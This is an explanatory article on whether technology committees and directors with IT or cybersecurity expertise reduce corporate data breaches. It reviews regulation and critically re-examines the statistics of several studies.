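# Technology-Expert Directors, Board Technology Committees and Corporate Cyber and IT Failures

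## What boards do about technology risk and who counts as an expert

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee its executives. The directors hire the chief executive, approve strategy and large spending, and question what management tells them. At a large listed company, most directors are outsiders who serve part-time. Regulators and investors now expect boards to oversee cybersecurity too, and some want companies to appoint directors with a technology background or give the subject its own board committee. *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, opens with a 2018 prediction by Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Jackson expected companies with relevant expertise in the boardroom to handle the cyber threat best. To test that prediction, we first need to establish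 what a board can do about a breach and which directors count as experts.

### Governing security without running it

In 2026 the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, published the fifth edition of its *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight*. The handbook firmly separates the role of the board, which governs, from that of management, which executes. The two agree on a risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk the company will accept to achieve its aims. Management then sets controls, budgets and procedures to match that appetite, and reports to the board on how they perform.

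Suppose engineers find a flaw in an old system that holds a company's customer records. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs cybersecurity, ranks it against hundreds of others and asks for money to replace the system. The directors learn of the flaw only if the CISO's report includes it. On the boards that *Inexpert Supervision* covers, that report came annually, quarterly or, in some cases, bimonthly. The directors can then ask why the replacement is late, approve the money, or hire an outside firm to check the CISO's account, but they can't fix the flaw themselves. Because an expert director can act on breaches only through other people, one would expect the effect to be slower and weaker than that of a good CISO.

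Boards divide their work among standing committees, each with a written charter. A technology committee oversees technology, often including cybersecurity, but few large companies use one to oversee cybersecurity. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), by the accounting firm EY, covers the 80 companies in the Fortune 100, the US companies with the highest revenue, that had made their yearly filings by the end of July 2025. Of these, 78% gave cybersecurity to the audit committee, 13% to a risk committee and 11% to a technology committee, with some using more than one. The technology committee's share was 9% in 2019. These figures cover only cybersecurity oversight, so they exclude technology committees that deal only with innovation or IT spending.

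Boards probably have practical reasons for assigning cybersecurity to the audit committee most often. US stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee but not a technology committee. The audit committee also already supervises financial controls, which run on IT systems, and the people who test those controls. According to EY's *Cyber disclosures* (2024), many of the risk committees that oversee cybersecurity are at financial companies, where regulators may require such a committee. The drawback of relying on audit committees is that companies fill them with people who understand accounts, and financial experts are rarely also cybersecurity experts.

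### Who counts as an expert

An IT-expert director has a degree or work experience in information technology; studies differ on which of the two they accept. A cyber-expert director has been directly responsible for cybersecurity, and far fewer directors qualify. A director who once ran a retailer's computer systems as chief information officer (CIO) is an IT expert, but is also a cyber expert only if the job included security.

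In a 2023 count of S&P 500 boards, the share with an "expert" was 12%, 43% or 95%, depending on how broadly the term is defined. Vallone and Frimpong, in *State of Cyber Awareness in the Boardroom*, sorted the companies into four groups. The first 12% had a "cyber expert" on the board, meaning a current or former CISO, or someone who had been CIO or chief executive of a company selling cybersecurity services. Another 31% had a technology executive of some other kind, such as a CIO or chief technology officer (CTO) from outside the security industry. A further 52% had only a director with an adjacent link, such as a seat on another technology company's board, a cybersecurity course or a junior IT job long ago. The remaining 5% had none of these.

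Even the 12% figure is generous, because it counts chief executives of security companies, who may never have defended a network. Only seven companies, 1.4% of the index, had a current or former CISO on the board. The count comes from NightDragon, which invests in security companies, and Diligent, which sells software to boards. Both benefit if boards worry about lacking security expertise, but their definitions are explicit enough for readers to apply a different standard.

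Looser counts of expert directors rely on companies' own descriptions of them. Each year a US listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which asks for their votes and includes a short biography of each board candidate. In 2024, 71% of the Fortune 100 companies EY examined mentioned cybersecurity in at least one of these biographies, up from 34% in 2018.

| Who counts | Companies | Share with at least one |
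|---|---|---|
| Current or former CISO | S&P 500, 2023 (Vallone and Frimpong) | 1.4% |
| CISO, or CIO or chief executive of a cybersecurity company | S&P 500, 2023 (Vallone and Frimpong) | 12% |
| Any director whom the company presents as having cybersecurity expertise | 1,000 companies from the Russell 3000 (*Inexpert Supervision*) | under 15% |
| Former CISO, CIO or CTO | 79 of the Fortune 100, 2024 (EY) | about 33% |
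| Cybersecurity appears in a biography | 79 of the Fortune 100, 2024 (EY) | 71% |
| Cybersecurity appears in a biography | 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 (EY) | 74% |

Comparing 12% with 71% exaggerates the role of the definition, because the Fortune 100 are also bigger than most S&P 500 companies. The two 2024 rows from EY allow a fairer comparison because they cover the same 79 companies. At 71% of them, a director's biography mentioned cybersecurity, but only a third disclosed a director who had worked as a CISO, CIO or CTO. So nearly four in ten, at a minimum, credited a director with some cybersecurity background but disclosed none who had held any of those jobs. The rise from 71% to 74% in 2025 amounts to about three companies.

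Companies can also revise director biographies without changing who sits on the board. EY reported that when large companies began to list experience with artificial intelligence, most of those that updated their biographies did so for existing directors. New appointments change the strict count slowly. Vallone and Frimpong quote a recruiter at the search firm Spencer Stuart who put the share of new S&P 500 directors with true cybersecurity experience at 4% in each of the previous three years.

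Directors themselves are lukewarm about adding technology experts to boards. *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness* (Geller, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey by the advisory firm BDO in which nearly half of more than 200 US directors thought board members need cybersecurity expertise. But in PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which drew on about 600 directors, 27% rated specialized expertise in fields such as cybersecurity as very important in their next candidate, while 81% said the same of fit with the board's culture.

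### What US regulators require

The SEC (2022) proposed a rule that would have required companies to name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise, both in the annual report and in the proxy statement for board elections. A company with no such director would not have had to say so. The SEC declined to define expertise and instead listed factors to consider, including past work (for example as a security officer, auditor or incident-response manager), a relevant degree or certificate, and "knowledge, skills, or other background" in cybersecurity. The last of these is broad enough to cover many of the directors with only an adjacent link to the field. To reassure candidates, the SEC stated that being named as an expert would not increase a director's legal liability.

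Supporters told the SEC that investors needed the information to vote on directors. Opponents replied that cybersecurity is the same kind of risk as others that boards oversee without specialists. They also warned that the rule would push companies to recruit from a very small pool of candidates, and one feared that paying for an expert director would take money from the company's defenses. NACD stressed in its comment letter that boards and management have distinct roles and that management has the power to control the risk.

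The SEC's (2023) final rule dropped the proposed requirement that companies disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise. The SEC was persuaded that management largely designs and runs effective security, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee that work well without specialist knowledge. It also said that a company that considers board expertise necessary would probably disclose it anyway. The SEC's explanation of this judgment about oversight cites no figures on breaches. Companies must still describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and how management handles it, and they must report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

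*Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) reported that the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, had withdrawn proposed cybersecurity rules for brokers, exchanges and investment advisers. Those proposals were separate from the 2023 rule for public companies, which NACD still treated as binding in 2026.

While the SEC asks companies for disclosure, New York's Department of Financial Services imposes duties on the boards of the banks, insurers and other financial companies it supervises. Its 2023 rules require boards to have "sufficient understanding of cybersecurity-related matters to exercise oversight" (quoted in *Inexpert Supervision*). A company could try to meet this standard by recruiting an expert or training its existing directors. Boards must also approve the cybersecurity plan every year and receive timely reports of significant incidents from the CISO. Federal rules have required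 bank boards to oversee information security since 2001, which is one reason findings from banks may not apply to other companies.

### Three accounts of what an expert might change

Jackson's prediction and the SEC's final rule rest on different ideas of what a director is for. Most research on boards uses agency theory, which assumes that managers will not always act in shareholders' interests. A CISO may buy the wrong tools, avoid tedious work or leave bad news out of the report. In this view, the board exists to catch such failures, and a director who has run security should catch more of them. Supporters compare this to accounting, where many studies associate financial experts on the audit committee with better financial reporting. The analogy is imperfect because management produces the accounts that those experts check, whereas a breach depends partly on an attacker outside the company's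 control.

If cyber-expert directors help by monitoring, their companies should suffer fewer successful attacks, other things being equal, and directors with only an adjacent link to cybersecurity should make little difference. Recorded breaches could still rise, because most datasets contain only breaches that were detected and made public. A board that asks harder questions may uncover intrusions that would have stayed hidden, and may insist on disclosing them.

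A second view is that the expert director mainly gives advice. Such a director knows which security chief to hire, whom to call during an attack and which large IT projects tend to go wrong. A broad IT background may therefore be as useful as a career in security. The benefits should appear in recovery from incidents and in technology projects as much as in the number of breaches. Because companies can also buy advice, an expert director should help most at those that lack such knowledge. In 2025, 99% of the Fortune 100 companies that EY examined disclosed using an independent outside adviser on cybersecurity. An expert director may therefore add less at the largest companies than at smaller ones.

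The third account comes from institutional theory, which holds that organizations facing uncertainty adopt practices that look proper, whether or not they work. They follow regulators, copy their peers and take guidance from professional bodies. Appointing an expert to the board can be one such practice. If this account is right, appointments should cluster after new rules and notorious breaches, companies should revise directors' biographies faster than they change the board's membership, and failures should continue at the same rate. Boards can do all this sincerely. In the interviews for *Inexpert Supervision*, directors without expertise generally believed that their oversight was adequate. NACD raises a related danger, that the other directors will leave the whole subject to the one expert. An appointment could then weaken oversight by the rest of the board.

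Each of the three accounts could be true of some companies, and researchers cannot distinguish them by comparing breach counts alone. Finding no difference between boards with and without experts would fit the third account, but it would also fit the first if experts prevented some breaches and uncovered as many others. More useful evidence includes which kind of expert shows an effect, whether the appointment came before or after the trouble, and whether detection became faster.

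Most studies that look for such patterns use company records, and their usual unit is the firm-year, which is one company observed in one year. Following 500 companies for ten years gives 5,000 firm-years. Large companies may attract both more technology directors and more attackers, so researchers try to separate the influence of the directors from that of size, industry and other measured traits, which are called control variables. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when a pattern at least as strong would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if no real relationship existed. A significant result can still be too small to matter, and it does not show that the directors caused the pattern.

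## Technology committees and reported breaches

In *The relationship between board-level technology committees and reported security breaches*, Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) studied breaches reported from 2005 to 2014. They found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one, the opposite of what we would expect if the committees prevented breaches. The difference came mainly from young committees and attacks from outside the company, and it faded as committees became more established.

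The committees probably did not cause the breaches, since directors don't run a company's systems. Higgs and colleagues argue that a company can create a committee to signal that it can detect and respond to breaches, and they report that share prices fell less after outside attacks when a committee existed. If so, companies with committees may report more breaches because they detect more of them. But a board may also create a committee in response to a breach, or hackers may prefer to target the kinds of companies that create committees.

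### How better oversight can raise the count

Most of this research draws on one list of breaches. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group in San Diego, has compiled it since 2005 from government agencies and news reports. Because the list holds only breaches that someone detected and made public, the rate that researchers observe is a product:

reported rate = chance of a breach × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

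The chance of detection here applies only to breaches that happened, and the chance of disclosure only to those detected. Suppose, with invented figures, that a committee prevents one breach in five but also makes the company much better at noticing the rest:

| | Chance of a breach | Chance of detection | Chance of disclosure | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a committee | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1.0% |
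| With a committee | 4% | 70% | 50% | 1.4% |

In this example, breaches fall by a fifth while reports rise by two fifths, so a researcher who sees only the last column would conclude that the committee does harm. In general, a one-fifth cut in breaches leaves the number of reports unchanged if the share of breaches that become public grows by a quarter. Here that share grows by three quarters, from 20% to 35%. The effect depends on poor detection at the start, because a company that already notices 90% of its breaches can't raise its count by much, however good its new committee is.

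Boards have less freedom over disclosure than over detection, at least where customers' data is involved. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) report in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* that by 2009 most US states required companies to notify residents whose personal information had been exposed. Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota had no such law from 2005 to 2014, and many states did not require their governments to collect and publish the notices. A company that lost no personal information had no duty under these laws to tell anyone. To check the list's coverage, Kamiya and colleagues searched the news for cyberattacks in 2012 and found 14, all of which were on the list. This suggests good coverage of attacks that reached the press, but a news search can't turn up breaches that nobody noticed or that a company kept to itself.

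Better detection would explain why young committees account for the result. A new committee might ask for a thorough check of the company's systems, which turns up intrusions that began years earlier. Reports would jump, then fall back once the company had dealt with the old cases and repaired the weaknesses. Better detection would also explain the link with outside attacks, because hackers try to stay hidden, while employees usually know when they have lost a laptop.

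Reverse causation would produce much the same pattern. If a board sets up a committee in response to a breach, the committee will be new in the year of that breach. By the time the committee is five years old, the company will probably have returned to its usual breach rate. A difference between old and young committees also doesn't mean that any one committee improved with age. Companies that created committees early may differ from those that created them later, for example by having had stronger security all along.

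Dates could help distinguish between these explanations. For each breach, a researcher would need to know when the intruder got in, when the company found out, when the public found out, and when the board created its committee. If many boards created committees just after breaches were disclosed, that would suggest reverse causation. Intrusions that began before the committee existed but were discovered soon after it was created would suggest better detection, especially if the board created the committee before anyone suspected a problem. Researchers could also count only intrusions that began after the committee was in place. If companies with committees still reported more breaches, and were no better at detecting them, the most likely explanation would be that these companies attract more attackers. Fear of a breach is harder to date, since a board may be responding to a consultant's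 warning or a breach at a competitor. Board minutes would help, but companies rarely publish them.

The studies' definition of a technology committee is also a problem. Harrast and Swaney (2019), in *What is the role of the board-level technology committee?*, read the charters of 50 such committees and found that they focus mainly on strategic risk, meaning the risk of backing the wrong technology in the company's own products. Under half of the charters covered operational risk, which includes breaches. A committee that spends its meetings on product plans has no obvious way to improve the detection of intruders. If companies with such committees still report more breaches, that would favor the explanation that technology-heavy companies are more likely both to form these committees and to attract hackers. Researchers could test this by comparing committees with different charters.

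### A large effect that rests on five breaches

Haislip, Lim and Pinsker's (2017) conference paper, *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, covers companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, from 2005 to 2013. Following Higgs and colleagues, they searched a database for board committees with "technology" in their names. They then confirmed each committee in the company's proxy statements. Of the 9,633 firm-years in the sample, 127 include a reported breach and 230 have a technology committee.

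The model is a logistic regression, which estimates how each trait changes the odds of a reported breach, meaning the chance that one happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It adjusts for company size, debt, profitability, weak internal controls, industry, year and several other traits. The coefficient for a technology committee is 1.056. Coefficients in this kind of model are natural logarithms, so the odds of a reported breach are e<sup>1.056</sup>, or about 2.9, times as high with a committee as without. The p-value is 0.006, well below the usual threshold for significance.

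The raw numbers show a much weaker association than the model does. A committee was present in five of the 127 firm-years with a breach (3.9%) and in 2.4% of the others, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.25). Companies reported breaches in 5 of 230 firm-years with a committee (2.2%) and in 122 of 9,403 without one (1.3%). If two of those five breaches had gone unreported, the two rates would have been the same. The raw odds of a reported breach are about 1.7 times as high with a committee, and the model's adjustments raise that figure to 2.9. Such adjustments are legitimate, but the usual formulas for statistical significance become unreliable with so few events. Even taken at face value, the model's p-value implies a range of roughly 1.4 to 6 times.

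Better detection alone could arithmetically produce a ratio of 2.9. Breaches are rare enough in this sample that odds and probabilities are nearly equal. If committees had no effect on the number of breaches, companies with a committee would need to detect and disclose 2.9 times as large a share of them. That share can't exceed 100%, so companies without a committee could have reported at most about 35% of their breaches. If committees also prevented a fifth of breaches, that maximum falls to about 28%. Neither figure is absurd, and the invented example above used 20%. But nobody has measured the true share, so we can't tell whether detection does explain the ratio.

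Haislip and colleagues interpret the committee result as evidence of better detection and reporting. They also found that companies whose chief financial officer had an IT background reported fewer breaches, which they interpret as better prevention. Interpreted this way, either more or fewer reported breaches can count in favor of expertise. The direction of the association may also be unstable. The 2017 paper linked chief executives with IT expertise to more reported breaches, while *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers 2005 to 2017, links them to fewer.

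The paper also examines companies that had both a technology committee and either a chief executive (15 firm-years) or a chief financial officer (25 firm-years) with an IT background. None had a reported breach. Haislip and colleagues took this as some evidence of successful prevention, but it is almost no evidence either way because the groups are small and breaches are rare. Breaches occurred in only 1.3% of all firm-years, so one would expect 0.2 breaches in the group of 15 and 0.3 in the group of 25. Even if no firm-year belongs to both groups, the chance of seeing no breach in 40 firm-years is about 59% with no protective effect at all.

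Haislip and colleagues also tried to correct for the fact that boards choose whether to have a technology committee. They used a Heckman two-stage model, which first predicts which companies will have a committee, then adds a correction based on that prediction to the breach model. The committee coefficient changed little, to 1.124. The method works best when the first stage includes traits that make a committee more likely but have no separate connection to breaches. Their candidates for such traits include volatile earnings and a low-cost business strategy, but in their raw comparison both differ significantly between firm-years with and without a breach. Company size may explain some of that difference. Another candidate, being in a high-technology industry, could plausibly attract attackers directly.

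The correction also can't show whether the committee or the breach came first. The model pairs a committee with a breach in the same year, so a board that responded to a March breach by creating a committee in September could add to the apparent effect. Haislip and colleagues acknowledge that companies with committees may really suffer more breaches, and they call for later research designed to test causation.

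### Comparing each company with itself

*Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank's doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, uses far more data, covering 70,606 firm-years from 2004 to 2021 and 1,080 breaches. Frank examined technology committees, separate cybersecurity committees, and directors with backgrounds in technology, cybersecurity, consulting or the Big Four accounting firms. In simple regressions, most of these were associated with more breaches, as in the earlier studies. With firm fixed effects, which compare each company with itself over time, cybersecurity committees were associated with significantly fewer breaches.

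The two methods can disagree because they make different comparisons. Consider a hypothetical sample of 100 banks and 100 manufacturers, each observed for ten years, in which hackers target the banks far more often. Every bank creates a committee halfway through, and the committee prevents some breaches. No manufacturer ever creates one.

| Invented example | Firm-years | Breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
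| Banks before the committee | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Banks with the committee | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Manufacturers, no committee | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

A simple regression compares the 5% breach rate in firm-years with a committee to the 2.7% rate (40 out of 1,500) in all other firm-years. Committees therefore seem to go with a breach rate nearly twice as high. A regression with firm fixed effects compares the banks' later years with their own earlier years and finds that the rate fell from 6% to 5%. Fixed effects remove whatever stays constant about a company, such as being a bank, even if the researcher never measured it.

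Frank attributes the positive results to reverse causation, with boards strengthening their oversight after an incident, and advises boards to act before one. That explanation may well be right, but permanent differences between companies would produce the same switch in sign even if no board reacted to a breach, as with the banks in this example.

Company fixed effects, which compare each company with itself over time, don't remove reverse causation and can make a committee seem to reduce breaches when it doesn't. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of a breach every year, whatever its board does, and its directors create a cybersecurity committee the year after a breach. The years without the committee are then certain to include a breach, while the years with it will probably include none. The company seems to have improved, although its risk never changed. If the board instead creates the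 committee in the same year as the breach, the committee looks harmful. A researcher could check for this by tracking the breach rate year by year before and after each committee's creation, and by leaving out committees that followed a breach at the same company.

Other changes may also coincide with a new committee. A new chief executive might create one, replace the CISO and double the security budget in the same year, and the committee's estimated effect would then include the effects of the other changes. Fixed effects can't correct for such changes, or for changes in detection. The true reduction in breaches is larger than the recorded one if cybersecurity committees help companies notice more breaches, and smaller if companies become more guarded about disclosure when they create one.

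The large sample also helps less than it appears to, because with firm fixed effects only companies that gained or lost a committee during the period provide direct evidence of its effect, and most companies probably did neither. Still, Frank's negative association is more favorable to board oversight than anything in the simple comparisons, and it concerns committees whose stated job is cybersecurity. Meeuwisse's master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam also found that companies with a cyber committee were less likely to suffer a breach.

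### Risk committees and successful attacks

Kamiya and colleagues report that companies whose boards pay more attention to risk management suffer fewer successful cyberattacks. The paper counts a board as attentive if one of its committees has the word "risk" in its name. An "Audit and Risk Committee" qualifies, but a "Technology Committee" does not, even if it spends every meeting on cybersecurity. The measure also ignores whether any member knows about computers, so the finding does not directly test whether board expertise helps prevent attacks.

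Their sample covers US companies from 2005 to 2014 and includes only hacking and malware attacks that exposed personal information, not lost laptops or employees' mistakes. They found 188 such attacks on 144 companies. After they merged repeated attacks on the same company in the same year, 153 firm-years had an attack and 47,310 had none, a rate of about 0.32% a year.

In the raw data, 10.4% of companies that suffered an attack had a risk committee, against 4.7% of the rest. Financial companies drive this gap, which resembles the technology-committee result. Without them, the shares are about 3% and 2%, and the difference is not significant. After Kamiya and colleagues adjust for size, industry, Fortune 500 membership and other traits, the relationship reverses, and companies with a risk committee are less likely to be attacked. The coefficient is −0.276 in a probit model, which is similar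 to logistic regression. For a company that would otherwise face a 0.32% chance of an attack in a given year, this corresponds to a chance of about 0.13%, or one fewer attack in every 540 company-years.

The p-value is 0.079, which misses the conventional threshold, and the estimate depends on at most 16 attacked firm-years with a risk committee. A later version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020), extended the period to 2017 and found 307 attacks on 224 companies. The coefficient grew in magnitude to −0.412 and was significant at the 1% level.

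Timing may partly explain why risk committees are associated with fewer attacks while technology committees are associated with more reported breaches. Kamiya and colleagues record a company's traits in the fiscal year before an attack, so they don't count a committee created in response to it. This matters because they found that companies became more likely to have a risk committee after an attack. Regulation may also contribute to the difference. If a bank has a risk committee because its regulator requires one, we can infer little from that about whether the directors feared a breach.

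A risk committee may also uncover fewer hidden intrusions than a technology committee, which would make its benefits easier to see in the number of reported breaches. This is speculation. A more ordinary explanation is that companies with a formal risk committee may manage all their risks more carefully, and the committee is just a sign of that care. The adjustments account for company size and finances but not for the quality of the security team.

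Findings on other features of boards are no more settled. Kamiya and colleagues found in 2018 that board size, the share of outside directors and whether the chief executive also chaired the board did not predict attacks. By contrast, *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches*, a study of 271 US breaches from 2004 to 2012, found fewer breaches at companies with smaller boards and more financial expertise. Both studies used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list for mostly the same years, although the 2018 paper included only hacking and malware breaches. Since their results conflict even on board size, which is easy to measure, a single result about a rare type of committee deserves caution.

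### Outside ratings and a change in the law

External security ratings offer a way around the problem of hidden breaches because they don't depend on what a company notices or admits. Bitsight, a cybersecurity ratings company, scores organizations from 250 to 900 on signs of security that outsiders can observe. For a joint Bitsight and Diligent study, Frimpong, Schindlinger and Vadala matched these ratings with board data for 4,149 companies in seven countries. The ratings miss weaknesses that can't be seen from outside.

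According to the press release on Business Wire, companies with either an audit committee or a specialized risk committee had an average Bitsight rating of 710, against 650 for companies with neither. Bitsight classes both averages as intermediate. The comparison is weak evidence about technology committees, because the higher-rated group includes companies with only an ordinary audit committee, and "specialized" covers any committee for cyber, risk or safety. Frimpong and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group without adjusting for company size, country or industry. Large listed companies nearly always have an audit committee, so those with neither are probably unusual in other ways. Bitsight, like Diligent, also benefits if boards worry about cybersecurity.

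A more careful approach is to study an outside event that pushes boards to act before they have had a breach. In *Across the Pond*, Klein, Manini and Shi (2021) used the 2016 adoption of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law that also applies to US companies with European users. They compared the proxy statements of 2,093 US companies from before and after the adoption, then counted reported breaches from 2017 to 2019. To limit reverse causation, they excluded companies that had suffered a cyberattack between 2005 and 2014 and adjusted for breaches in 2015 and 2016.

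Klein and colleagues found that companies whose boards newly gave cyber risk to a technology committee had fewer breaches afterwards (logistic coefficient −0.86, or about 58% lower odds). Higgs and colleagues found the reverse, but the newer committee assignments studied here give this design two advantages over theirs: the board change comes before the breaches, and the committee's responsibility for cyber risk is explicit. None of Klein and colleagues' four measures of earlier cyber risk predicted which boards would make this change, so fear of a breach is a less obvious explanation here.

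The numbers are again tiny, however. The share of boards that gave cyber risk to a technology committee rose from 1.15% to 2.34%, or from about 24 companies to 49. Even a breach rate of 2% a year would produce only one or two breaches among 25 companies over three years. Excluding companies with earlier attacks removed only 16, whereas Kamiya and colleagues counted 144 such companies over the same decade. Other filters had already cut the sample by more than half, but it may still include some boards that were reacting to an old breach.

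The GDPR also doesn't explain which boards changed their oversight, since it applied to nearly all the companies, and those with more European business were no more likely to make changes. The boards that acted did so voluntarily, and may have been better run in general. In support of this, the same analysis found that companies that newly mentioned the word "cyber" in their proxy statements also had fewer breaches, with a coefficient of −1.62, nearly twice as large as the one for technology committees. Mentioning the word doesn't itself prevent breaches, so at least part of what Klein and colleagues measured must be some wider difference between these companies and the rest.

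## Directors' IT backgrounds and the number of breaches

A technology committee may consist of people who know little about technology, so researchers have also examined individual directors' education, work history and other board seats. Some of these studies link technology backgrounds to fewer breaches, but the most detailed one includes so few expert directors that chance could easily explain its main results. Studies of chief executives with IT backgrounds cover more cases, but some link these backgrounds to fewer breaches and others to more.

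### Board ties to technology companies

Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied public Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. They examined whether the chief executive had worked in IT and whether the board had interlocks with technology companies, meaning that the same person served on both boards. They found that both traits reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger companies compared with smaller ones, and that they reinforced each other.

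This result is about how the effect of a tie changes with company size. In a simple model of this kind,

effect of a tie on breach risk = b + d × company size

and the finding is that d is negative. Whether a tie lowers the risk at a particular company depends on b as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tie raises the yearly chance of a breach from 3% to 5% at smaller companies and leaves it at 6% at larger ones. Ties would then look better at larger companies than at smaller ones without having prevented a single breach.

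Even so, the direction is surprising, since expert advice would seem to matter most at smaller companies. Li and colleagues start from the idea that size gives a company more resources but also more bureaucracy and resistance to change. Perhaps advice helps more when a company has the resources to act on it. Or perhaps a very large organization changes its habits only when both its chief executive and its board understand technology, which would explain why the two traits work better together. The study can't show whether expertise helps a company too small to employ a security team, because even the smaller members of the Fortune 500 have revenues in the billions of dollars.

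A tie to a technology company also differs from personal expertise. A retired banker who sits on a chipmaker's board has such a tie, while a former CISO with no other board seat does not. Vallone and Frimpong put directors with this kind of link in their loosest group, well below former security chiefs. If ties do reduce breaches, it may be because directors who have them hear about new threats early or know whom to call for help. Or companies already serious about technology may find it easier to recruit directors from technology boards, in which case the tie is a sign of good security rather than a cause.

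### Directors with IT degrees

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an anonymous conference manuscript from 2025, measures directors' education. It covers 3,811 US listed companies from 2010 to 2021, for a total of 22,106 firm-years. The researchers took data on cyberattacks from Audit Analytics, a commercial database of incidents that listed companies have disclosed, and matched 428 attacks to their sample.

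A director counts as an IT expert under this measure if any degree or certificate in the director's record contains a keyword from a long list. The list includes "computer", "computing" and the main professional security certificates, but also a master's degree in library science and a certificate in using Microsoft Office. Work experience doesn't count, so a former CISO who studied history and never took a listed certificate is not classed as an expert.

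The researchers then relate the number of attacks on a company in a given year to the share of its directors who are IT experts. They adjust for industry, year, company size, profitability, research spending, board size and other traits. Companies with a larger share of experts had significantly fewer attacks of three types:

- phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing information (coefficient −0.018)
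- misconfiguration, in which an attacker exploits wrong security settings (−0.011)
- unauthorized access, for example with stolen passwords (−0.030)

Directors' IT backgrounds were not associated with fewer attacks overall. The coefficient for all attacks is positive (0.050) and far from statistically significant, as are the coefficients for malware and for attacks whose type the company did not disclose.

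The manuscript explains this pattern with socio-technical systems theory, which holds that organizations depend on people as well as machines. Phishing, misconfiguration and unauthorized access exploit human weaknesses, so training and awareness can prevent them, whereas malware calls for technical defenses. On this view, directors with IT degrees mainly improve a company's culture. In support, the researchers found that companies with more such directors used more cybersecurity terms in their annual reports, and found no sign that they spent more on IT.

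The evidence for this explanation is weak. A company can write more about cybersecurity without becoming more careful, and technology companies have more reason than most to mention it. The manuscript's proxy for IT spending is selling, general and administrative expense, which also includes items such as advertising and executive pay. Human and technical attacks also overlap, because malware often arrives in a phishing email, and the database allows one attack to count under both types.

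The estimated effects are larger than they first appear. The manuscript reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in board expertise is associated with 6% fewer phishing attacks, but one standard deviation is only one percentage point of the board's membership (0.010). Replacing one member of a nine-person board with an IT expert raises the share by 11 points. According to the model, that appointment would cut phishing attacks by about two thirds of the average rate and unauthorized access by more than 80%. Effects that large would be remarkable for a part-time director who can act only through other people.

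### How few directors the result depends on

The manuscript's summary figures suggest why the effects are so large. The following calculations are not in the manuscript and are approximate because they use its rounded figures.

On average, 0.1% of a company's directors were IT experts. One expert on a board of nine is 11%, so just under 1% of firm-years had an expert, or about 200 of the 22,106. The standard deviation implies a similar number. A separate breakdown by industry gives an average of 0.005 IT directors. If that is a head count, about 110 firm-years had one expert each. The true number is probably between 110 and 200.

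Phishing attacks occurred at a rate of 0.3% a year. At that rate, we would expect between 0.3 and 0.6 phishing attacks in the firm-years with an expert, so the most likely number is zero even if experts make no difference.

If the number was in fact zero, we can work out roughly what the regression would show. The coefficient measures how much the attack rate changes as the share of experts rises from 0 to 1. Between companies with no expert and companies with one expert in nine, the rate would fall by 0.003 while the share rose by 0.11. The coefficient would then be −0.003 ÷ 0.11, or about −0.027. The manuscript reports −0.028 before it adjusts for company traits. The other two types match just as closely:

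| Type of attack | Average yearly rate | Attacks expected in 110 to 200 firm-years | Coefficient if none occurred | Reported coefficient, before adjusting for company traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.3% | 0.3 to 0.6 | −0.027 | −0.028 |
| Misconfiguration | 0.2% | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.018 | −0.019 |
| Unauthorized access | 0.4% | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.036 | −0.036 |
| Malware | 0.5% | 0.6 to 1.0 | −0.045 | +0.015 |
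| Undisclosed type | 0.6% | 0.7 to 1.2 | −0.054 | +0.067 |

So companies with an IT-expert director very likely had no attacks of the first three types. The positive coefficients in the last two rows correspond to roughly one malware attack and two attacks of undisclosed type. The total of about three is close to the two to four attacks expected at the average rate.

One more incident would reverse any of the three favorable results. For example, one phishing attack in 200 firm-years is a rate of 0.5%, which is above the average, so the coefficient would become positive. One of the attacks of undisclosed type may well have been phishing. If experts had no effect, the chance of seeing none of the three types in these firm-years would still be about 17% to 37%.

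The manuscript nevertheless reports p-values below 0.001 for all three of these unadjusted coefficients. The likely reason is the way it estimates the margin of error. The usual formula for the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of a coefficient, is approximately

standard error = spread of attacks ÷ (spread of expertise × √number of firm-years)

For phishing, this gives a standard error of 0.061 ÷ (0.010 × 149), or about 0.041. The coefficient of −0.028 is then less than one standard error from zero, while statistical significance requires about two. Misconfiguration and unauthorized access also fall well short. Many researchers instead use robust standard errors, which allow the outcome to vary more in some groups than in others. This is normally sensible, but when a small group has no attacks, its outcomes don't vary, so the robust formula treats its attack rate as almost exactly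 known. The standard error for phishing then falls to about 0.004, which would produce p-values like those in the manuscript.

Most of the manuscript's further checks can't solve this problem, because they reuse the same directors and the same absence of attacks. The researchers measured expertise one, two and three years before the attack, compared companies with their industry averages, and randomly dropped a quarter of the firm-years without experts. They also matched directors to the year a breach began instead of the year the company reported it. This last check addresses an important timing problem, but it leaves even fewer usable attacks.

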